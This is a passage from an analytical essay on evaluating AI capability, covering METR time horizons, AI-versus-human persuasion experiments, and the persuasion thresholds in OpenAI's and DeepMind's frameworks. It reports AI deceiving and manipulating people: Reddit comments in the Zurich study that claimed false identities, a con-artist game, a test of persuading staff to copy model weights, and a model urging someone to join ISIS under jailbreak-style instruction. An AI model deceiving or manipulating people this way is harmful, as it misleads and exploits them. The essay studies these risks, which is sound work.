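| A third always, a third never, a third coin tosses | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Whether one success is enough depends on the work. A mathematician with a proof checker can let an agent try all night and keep the one proof that passes. But if an agent sends every contract it drafts to a client, the client receives the bad ones too. Retrying helps only if someone can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. Even then, as Wiblin notes, it helps only with tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

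Real agents are more like the lower row of the table than the upper one. Zhao summarises two analyses of METR's data from 2026. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, it was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and Ord's model were true.

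So requiring success every time lowers the result less than the coin-toss calculation suggests, and allowing retries raises it less. This helps an employer who can find out in advance which tasks the agent always completes, because they could give those to the agent and keep people for the rest. An average success rate doesn't identify these tasks, but repeated runs on the employer's own work might.

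The uneven difficulty also makes "80%" ambiguous. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task but on far fewer than 80% of all one-hour tasks, because some are much harder than the typical one. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that switching between these two meanings changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Forecasters who use an 80% horizon should specify which meaning they intend.

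### Is 50% the right rate?

METR chose 50% mainly because it is the easiest rate to measure well. A few broken tasks or unlucky runs make little difference near the middle of the curve. The measured speed of progress also seems to change little with the chosen rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher rates to follow a similar trend, though it hasn't measured them. A tool that works half the time can also be very useful when its output is quick to check, as code often is.

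A 50% success rate is hardest to justify when people use the time horizon to predict who will lose their job. If a worker does 2,000 tasks a year, a replacement that succeeds at half of them leaves 1,000 failures for someone else to find and fix. An 80% success rate leaves 400, and a 99% rate leaves 20. Whether 20 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and how often the worker failed. METR's tasks provide little evidence about the harm, since very few of them penalize a single mistake.

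It seems best to keep the 50% success rate for comparing models over time and to use a different rate for judging replacement. That rate should be how often the people who now do the job succeed on the same tasks, with the same knowledge of the project. If bookkeepers get 97% of a firm's accounts right, 97% is a better standard than 50% or 99%, unless the machine's mistakes are more expensive than theirs. METR doesn't report this rate, and its data on human failures are a poor substitute because of the way it paid people.

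METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It points out that its tasks cover a limited range, that the people it compares AI with are new to the work, and that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results a program can't score. None of the tasks in the original study required the agent to cooperate or compete with anyone. Human working time may not be a good measure of difficulty for tasks that do, because a salesperson who hasn't persuaded a customer in an hour may only annoy him by staying longer, whereas a programmer who fails in an hour may well succeed in a day.

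## Persuasion: AI against laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

METR's tasks don't involve other people, but researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, have tested how well AI can change people's minds. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and 295 human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before they collected the data.

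### The scale and the control conversation

The first three experiments were about political attitudes. Each participant answered three questions about a stance on a UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average measured their agreement with it. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

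People's answers can drift between two ratings even if nobody tries to persuade them, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The percentage-point shift is the difference in average agreement between the persuasion group and the control group after their conversations, adjusted for each person's first rating. If both groups start at 50, and the persuasion group ends at 64 and the control group at 51, the shift is 13 points.

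The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg. The models shifted opinion by about 13 points on average.

### Five groups of humans

The researchers compared AI with several groups of people, and gave the most skilled groups more money and more time to prepare.

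| Group | People | Hourly pay | Selection and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | Top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament, with about 13 conversations each as practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
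| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Chose the issues, had about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | The same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best random laypeople earned a £10 bonus. In each of the other groups, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. For each conversation, selected laypeople and debaters also received a bonus, averaging £8 to £10, that depended on how their results compared with AI's.

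AI was ahead of every group, but its lead over random laypeople was twice its lead over coached debaters, so a headline that gives the size of AI's lead without naming the comparison group could be off by a factor of two. Results can also vary among "ordinary people". Selected laypeople came from the same website as the random ones but shifted opinion 50% more. Talent may explain some of that difference, but the selected laypeople also had better pay, four days' notice and hours of practice.

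The debaters had very strong credentials. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The canvassers had less preparation but far more experience with strangers, with a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They still did slightly worse than the debaters. Typing political arguments may not be a good test of canvassers, who normally speak to people.

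For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they used 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance.

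Coaching improved the debaters by about one point. The AI's leads over them in the table, 4.6 points before coaching and 4.1 after, suggest a smaller gain, but the two figures were calculated slightly differently. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment, the lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. That drop overstates the effect of coaching, because the AI must have done a little worse in the second experiment.

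### Was any single human better?

A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI.

However, these estimates would tend to hide an exceptionally persuasive person. A random layperson had only about eight conversations and a debater about 18, so each person's results are very noisy. To reduce this noise, the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above AI's by a statistically significant margin. The researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16.

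That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because chance would produce 16 false alarms only if all the persuaders were exactly as good as AI. Most were clearly worse, so fewer should appear. The three could be false alarms or could include someone unusually gifted, and testing them in many more conversations would show which. The small estimated differences between persuaders in the same group do show that such people are rare. The evidence therefore supports "AI is better than nearly everyone in these groups" more firmly than "no human can beat it".

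AI led on all ten issues, by roughly 3 to 10 points. Its lead was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups of listeners, defined by characteristics such as age and politics. The data for the other four can't rule out a tie, but they don't show that humans were better. The lead was largest among people who agreed least with the stance beforehand. This is partly to be expected, because someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

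### AI at human typing speed

In the first experiment, elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. The second experiment therefore included a slowed AI, whose messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds. At this length and speed, AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the humans' favour to 1.6 in AI's.

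The slowed AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation is based on only 13 averages, but it held among the human groups as well. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show whether AI would have kept its lead with long messages that arrived slowly.

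The full-speed comparison is the better test of replacement, even though the AI writes five times as much as the human, because an employer who replaces a worker with AI has no reason to slow the AI down. The slowed version tests whether AI argues better word for word, and against the best-prepared humans it apparently doesn't.

But a test of replacement should also let humans work as they normally would, and this one didn't. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A fundraiser who answers the same ten objections every day would have good answers ready to paste. By pasting them, the humans might have sent 200 words in a few seconds and closed part of the gap.

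On the telephone, an AI can't deliver 294 words in a second, because the listener has to hear them. The human would be quicker than in text, since 54 words in 95 seconds is only about a quarter of normal speaking speed. The tie at human typing speed is a reason to doubt that AI's lead over experts would carry over to phone calls, but only a trial by phone could settle the question.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A charity or a bank can't use a persuader who invents facts, however good the results. A test of replacement could therefore count any conversation with a material falsehood as a failure, as METR does with runs in which a model cheats.

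### Moving opinion and winning people over

The percentage-point shift doesn't define what counts as success in a single conversation. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a few people moved a great deal and the rest didn't move. A campaign that needs a majority cares more about how many opponents become supporters than about the average shift.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that, among people who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups, which included champion debaters. AI still failed to win over just over half of these opponents.

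Whether AI passes depends on the success rate the test requires. If AI has to convert more opponents than the best humans do, it passes comfortably. If it has to convert most opponents, it just misses, and every group of humans fails badly. If it has to convert nine in ten, we learn little about AI from the result, because no known persuader comes close. The Hacker News reader who asked how often seduction would have to work was asking what this rate should be. For persuasion, at least, we now know that the best-prepared humans convert roughly one opponent in three.

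The conversion rate also depends on how strongly the opponents feel. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 has not, despite moving four times as far. A tester could therefore raise the rate for both AI and humans by recruiting people who were only mildly opposed. Some of those people would cross the middle without any persuasion, because a person who answers 48 today may answer 52 tomorrow. These shifts don't bias the comparison between AI and humans, since the assignment was random, but they make the raw conversion rate overstate what the conversation achieved.

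The average shift uses every participant's responses and can detect small effects, so it is good for comparing persuaders. The conversion rate is easier to interpret and closer to what people usually mean by "persuade someone". A company that sets a threshold for dangerous persuasion, as OpenAI tried to do, has to choose one of these measures or use both.

### Giving away a pound

People can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the persuaders asked for money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, paid £140 an hour, competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

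Earlier work had found that conversations packed with information are very good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to act. So for this experiment Claude had new instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves in practice. An AI that passes a test of attitudes may fail a test of behaviour with the same instructions.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had the control conversation. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence has two parts:

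- The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.
- Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence higher.

Imagine that 75 people in 100 donate to a canvasser and give 70 pence each, for a total of £52.50. If 81 donate to the AI and give 83 pence each, the total is £67.23. These totals are invented, but they differ by the right amount, and they show that most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. If success means that a person gives something, the AI was only moderately better than the canvassers. If success means money raised, it was much better. (The second part is also less certain than the first, because the two groups of donors may contain different kinds of people. An AI that talks reluctant people into giving a few pence would lower its own average.)

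The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect has a wide confidence interval, from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's effect of 21.3 pence is less than twice the top of that range and 14 times the bottom. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

A pound that someone received a minute ago is also easy to give away. Appco's real donors gave an average of about £36 of their own money over those years. The experiment shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but someone who gives up 80 pence of a bonus might never give out their bank details.

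### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same stances, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

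The persistence of even 1.9 points is some evidence that people had not just been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but the effect is small for practical purposes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, whereas here only about 14% remained after most of a year. The models and participants differed, so the two results can't be combined into a single decay curve, but both suggest that a test should fix the date of the second measurement in advance. A campaign that talks to voters in January for a November election needs to know the effect at ten months, while one that talks to them the evening before needs only the first measurement.

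The people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later and could again give some of it away. By then, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. This matters less to a fundraiser than to a politician, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation even if the donor loses enthusiasm. It would matter a great deal for monthly donations, which a donor can cancel.

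### People who agreed to talk

All the listeners were paid volunteers from Prolific. Getting a stranger to stop and listen is a large part of a canvasser's work, but neither side had to do it in these experiments. If only one voter in twenty would chat with a campaign's AI for 15 minutes, a 13-point shift among those who did would average about two thirds of a point across all voters. A tester can reweight volunteers to match the wider population's ages and politics, but the sample would still leave out people who would have closed the chat window.

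The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. Much persuasion happens between people who already know each other, such as a doctor and a patient, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested. So the experiments show that AI was better than several kinds of expert at persuading willing strangers by text, but they don't show that it could replace a car dealer.

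### Trials in which AI tied or lost

Other studies have found much smaller leads for AI, or none. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average gap between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of people's scores), too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

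The average covers very different trials, though. The search ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several studies used GPT-3. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single written message and couldn't reply. This format removes much of the advantage AI had in Hackenburg's experiments, where it could answer each objection at once and at length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

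When Hölbling and colleagues account for several factors together, they find that AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But they estimate five such differences and a baseline from only twelve results, and in the same analysis, GPT-3 comes out as more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that the analysis may be fitting noise, and the GPT-3 result supports that warning.

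Written messages can still be a fair test for jobs that consist of writing them. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 people on divisive American political issues. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts in political persuasion, and more persuasive on some issues. A campaign that pays people to write leaflets would have reason to use an equally persuasive AI instead if it were cheaper.

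A trial in Israel used real conversations and still found no lead for AI. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had people discuss five policy questions in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram, and counted how often they switched between yes and no. People who talked to a bot built on GPT-4 switched on 19.2% of the questions, and those who talked to another person switched on 23.6%. Each group had 50 people, so the difference was 11 answers out of 250. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a tie or a modest lead for either side.

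Its design also removed AI's main advantage, the ability to overwhelm people with facts. A second model shortened each of the bot's messages and rewrote it in the participant's style. The resulting tie is consistent with what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down. But the humans in the Israeli trial weren't told to persuade anyone, while the bot was told to be assertive. Participants also knew whether they were talking to a machine.

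In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one of two answers to each question. The partner argued for the right answer about half of the time, and human partners earned money when they succeeded. People chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human. Without a partner, they would have chosen that answer about half of the time, so Claude changed roughly 17 answers in 100 and human partners roughly 10.

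A follow-up experiment found that DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it wrote more than three times as many words. This comparison is a little weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment. It still suggests that an AI can write far more than humans without being much more persuasive.

The quiz also shows what can happen when someone deals with the same persuader repeatedly. Claude's lead over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they became much less likely to follow its later advice. They didn't react this way to human partners. A customer who deals with the same AI salesperson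 every month might also learn to give its advice less weight, and an experiment with one conversation per issue would miss this.

AI's clearest defeat was in a real job, collecting late payments by phone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers. The lender randomly assigned some debts to either AI or human callers for the first few days. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. Humans then took over all the cases and most of the gap closed, but a year later borrowers who had first heard from the AI had still repaid almost one percentage point less. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

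On the first call that a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay, and borrowers broke more of the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less shameful than breaking one to a person. If so, giving the AI better arguments would only partly help.

The AI callers in this trial were primitive. The lender was upgrading its AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the AI's calls were shorter and more uniform than human ones. A current model would surely hold a better conversation. But unlike the newer experiments, the trial tested whether borrowers would pay their own money after a telephone call, and it followed repayments for a year. Even counting the savings on callers' wages, the AI was less cost-effective than humans except on small debts, where the two were equal. An employer deciding whom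 to replace would want the same calculation for a 2026 model.

Whether people know they are dealing with an AI may also matter. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was a machine, its success rate fell by 80%. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a more recent finding that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Both findings may be right, since reading a labelled argument about policy is very different from taking a sales call. If a test's result is meant to apply where the law requires disclosure, participants should be told that they are dealing with an AI.

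*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* found that AI sometimes does better than humans at debt collection. It outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when its instructions specified a suitable emotion, such as friendliness towards borrowers who were slightly late and sternness towards those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions specified the wrong emotion, AI did worse than the humans, because it followed them regardless of how the borrower reacted, whereas a human collector can abandon a bad script during the call.

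## OpenAI's attempt to set thresholds for persuasion

Persuasion experiments compare AI with particular groups of people, but they don't establish how persuasive a model must be before it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI tried to decide this in advance in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which defined four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) for persuasion and three other areas, including cyberattacks. With safeguards in place, a model's risk had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release it, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further. The company called the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

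OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce equally persuasive content at almost no cost.

### The four levels

| Level | OpenAI's wording | Comparator | Target population | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to reading a low-quality article" | A bad article | Not stated | Whatever a bad article achieves |
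| Medium | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human-written content" | An op-ed from a reputable source, or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | Not stated | Whatever those achieve |
| High | "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | A "change agent", not defined | Presumably a whole country | Whatever the change agent achieves |
| Critical | Can "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | None | Almost anyone | Close to 100% |

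For the first three levels, the required success rate is whatever the comparator achieves. This is sensible because a tester can measure both the model and the comparator, so nobody has to invent a percentage. But the two comparators for medium may set different thresholds. Conversation tends to persuade people more than a written message does, so a model might match an op-ed and still fall short of a conversation. By the conversational standard, current AI is well past medium, since it easily beat randomly chosen laypeople in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

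It is much harder to say whether AI has reached the high level. If a "country-wide change agent" is a national politician or the leader of a mass movement, much of that person's influence comes from fame and an organisation. If a tester compares an AI's speech with the politician's and hides the names, the politician loses those advantages. If the tester shows the names, the test measures fame as well as content.

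The number of listeners matters too. A leader who addresses ten million people and changes one mind in a hundred wins over 100,000. An AI that converts 48% of opponents, as Hackenburg's did, could match that total by talking to about 210,000 of them. OpenAI's wording concerns the quality of the content, but OpenAI also worries that such a model could dramatically affect elections, and that depends on how many people it persuades in total. A model could have the total effect of a change agent while being less persuasive per conversation.

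### What could show that a model had reached the critical level

"Almost anyone" implies a required success rate of perhaps 95% or 99%, and it stops the tester from leaving out stubborn people. "Against their natural interest" doesn't specify how large the sacrifice must be. It could cover anything from giving away £1 to signing away a house, and a donor who cares about a charity may not think giving to it is against her interest at all.

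An experiment with money could avoid most of that argument. Researchers could draw people at random from the population, offer them a choice between £100 and £50, and let the AI try to talk them into taking £50. Hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to prefer the smaller sum. The AI would probably have to lie, so the researchers would need to explain the deception afterwards and pay the difference. They would also need a control group in which a person simply asks participants to take £50, because some people do whatever a researcher asks.

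If the AI persuaded 59 people out of 59, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it would succeed with at least 95% of the population. If one person refused, they would need 93 people in total. Either result would show only that the AI can persuade almost anyone to give up £50. The researchers could raise the stakes and report how the success rate falls, but no ethics committee would let them put people's savings or safety at risk. So an experiment can't directly show that a model has reached the critical level in the sense that worried OpenAI.

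Showing that a model is below the level takes far fewer participants. If half of the first twenty people keep the £100, the model is far below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, similarly says of the company's tests in general that some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

The critical level also requires a higher rate than the danger does. OpenAI feared a weapon for extracting secrets and controlling states, but a spy needs only one official who knows the secret. A model that persuades one official in ten, and can approach fifty of them independently, has a 99.5% chance of persuading at least one. (The spy does have to hope that the other officials don't report the approach.)

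The framework's mock scorecard has more concrete tests. In one, the tester counts how many employees enter their login details after a phishing email. In others, the model tries to get people to donate to charity or install a browser extension. It also acts as a long-term digital "friend", and the tester compares its effect on someone's politics with a real person's. The outcomes are observable, but OpenAI left nearly all the rates as "X%". One exception is a test in which the model persuades no employees to try to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a rate of zero. But if the test involved 20 employees and none agreed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

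### Graders instead of the person who posted

OpenAI's published tests of real models were further from the critical level than its mock ones. One used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Models wrote replies to the posts, and human graders compared them with replies from forum members. OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, the chance that graders would rate a model's reply as more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. The system cards for o1 and o3-mini, the safety reports OpenAI published with those models, put OpenAI's best models of the time at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI rated o1 as medium for persuasion.

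A model can score at the 85th percentile without persuading 85% of people. If an ordinary reply changes the poster's mind 3% of the time, a reply that beats 85% of ordinary replies might still fail nine times in ten. The graders also judged which argument looked persuasive, not whether it persuaded them, and they didn't necessarily hold the opinion being challenged. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) add in *It's the Thought that Counts* that this kind of test doesn't let the model tailor its argument to the person it is trying to persuade.

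A percentile also can't distinguish the upper levels. A model whose replies beat every human reply would score 100 whether it persuaded 10% of posters or 90%. The test could help show that a model had passed the medium level, but not how close it was to persuading almost anyone.

### The delta, and the Zurich experiment

The forum has a more direct measure. When a comment changes someone's view, they can reply with a delta, the Greek letter that stands for change, and a short explanation. The original poster often awards the delta, but other readers can too. The measure therefore relies on people reporting that their own views have changed.

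A delta records a public statement, so it misses readers who change their minds and say nothing. Readers may also award one for a good point that moved them only slightly, since a partial change counts. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so they are probably easier to persuade than people who haven't.

Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to test AI persuasion between late 2024 and early 2025. Over about four months, they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on the forum without telling anyone there. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

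The experiment compared the AI with the forum's ordinary commenters, many of whom write only a quick reply, so the result doesn't show that AI beat people who were trying hard. Some of the AI's comments also falsely claimed to come from a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and readers may have trusted the supposed experience more than the argument. A person could have told the same lies, but the experiment had no group of human liars to compare with the AI.

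The forum's moderators complained to the university when they learned of the study in 2025. Participants had not agreed to take part, the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the false identities exploited people's sympathy on painful subjects. Kowal and colleagues note that the study raised severe ethical concerns even though it avoided topics such as extremism and incitement to crime. The researchers decided not to publish the paper.

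The secrecy had a scientific purpose, because people may argue differently if they know they are talking to a machine or taking part in an experiment. But the researchers could have kept much of that benefit by asking members to agree in advance to receive some AI replies over the following months, and revealing which ones at the end. The people who agreed might not be typical of the forum, a problem likely to be worse in romantic experiments.

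### Models instead of people

OpenAI also ran two games with no human targets. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get another to hand over imaginary money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to steer another into saying a codeword. A program can easily score both games by checking whether the payment or the codeword appears in the conversation.

The GPT-4.5 system card, from February 2025, reports that the model won the codeword game nearly three quarters of the time. It also reports that the model obtained a payment in more than half of its payment games, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3 of the other model's $100. Asking each target for less can raise the share who give.

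Kowal and colleagues object that such games rely on language models being adequate stand-ins for human minds, which many researchers dispute. The target in MakeMePay is also a model trained to be helpful, and it loses nothing by paying. To interpret the result, we would need to know how often a person with $100 of their own would pay the same con artist. MakeMeSay is even further from persuasion, because a target can say a word without changing any belief or giving anything up.

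### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit these criteria, but it didn't go through the five one by one. It also said that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions.

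This makes more sense for the persuasion OpenAI had observed than for the kind it had once feared. The 2023 rationale for the critical level described a model that could control nation-states, which would surely be severe enough to track. The 2023 definition of catastrophic harm already mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars, so a higher bar for damage can't be the whole explanation. Persuasion may have failed to qualify because it is hard to measure, or because people can sometimes be persuaded to change their minds back. But even persuasion that wears off can do permanent damage if people vote or send money in the meantime.

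*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company hadn't even kept it as a "research category", its new label for risks that it studies but doesn't yet track. That objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI created research categories partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and persuasion fits that description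 well.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a "systemic risk", alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and loss of control. Each of the other three has a three-tier scale, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can reveal an organised campaign that no test of a single conversation would show. But it can't stop a release, and OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own services.

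*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, after a model neared the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of October, OpenAI also reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One of them is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

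### DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen over the course of interactions with the model and result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

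DeepMind's threshold includes no human comparator or required success rate. It depends on total harm, so even a low success rate could be enough. If ten million people used a model during a bank run and it changed what one in a thousand did, it would affect 10,000 people. That model could conceivably meet the threshold while being far below OpenAI's critical level. DeepMind's threshold better reflects what makes persuasion dangerous, but a tester has to estimate how many people will use the model, for what purpose and with what consequences. Two testers with the same experimental results could easily disagree about whether a model had met it.

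The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". That definition would seem to exclude a companion chatbot that manipulated lonely users without anyone intending it. The new version also adds lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

A DeepMind representative told the news site Axios that the lab's new suite of manipulation tests includes human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). That avoids the main weakness of MakeMePay, but DeepMind still has to decide how large a change in those participants would count as "substantial".

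### Able to persuade, or willing to try

A persuasion test can also give a low score to a model that can persuade but refuses to. To separate refusal from inability, Kowal and colleagues created the Attempt to Persuade benchmark, which measures only whether a model tries. They count any message with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs or intended actions as an attempt.

The model under test talks to a second model playing a person whose belief starts at 0 to 20 on a 100-point scale, which leaves plenty of room for persuasion. A third model then decides whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. The topics range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Using models in place of people is less of a problem here than in MakeMePay, because the result doesn't depend on whether the simulated person is convinced. The simulation also lets researchers test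 topics that would be dangerous to try on real people.

Kowal and colleagues found that many models often argued for harmful positions when instructed to, and that jailbreaking (manipulating a model into ignoring its safeguards) could make them do so more often. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed an instruction to try to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS.

Both willingness and ability affect how much harm a model does. Suppose one model attempts 90% of harmful requests and persuades 2% of the people it tries to, while another attempts 5% and persuades 30%. The first succeeds in 1.8% of cases and the second in 1.5%, although the second is fifteen times as persuasive when it tries. The second is more worrying if someone removes its refusals. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed for this by assessing each model with and without safeguards.

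A forecaster also has to choose whether to count refusals as failures. A milestone about what AI is able to do should ignore refusals, because otherwise a change in a company's policy could look like a loss of ability. If the milestone is about replacing fundraisers or salespeople, refusals should count as failures, because an employer can't use a system that won't make the pitch.

### Can a benchmark measure "superhuman persuasion"?

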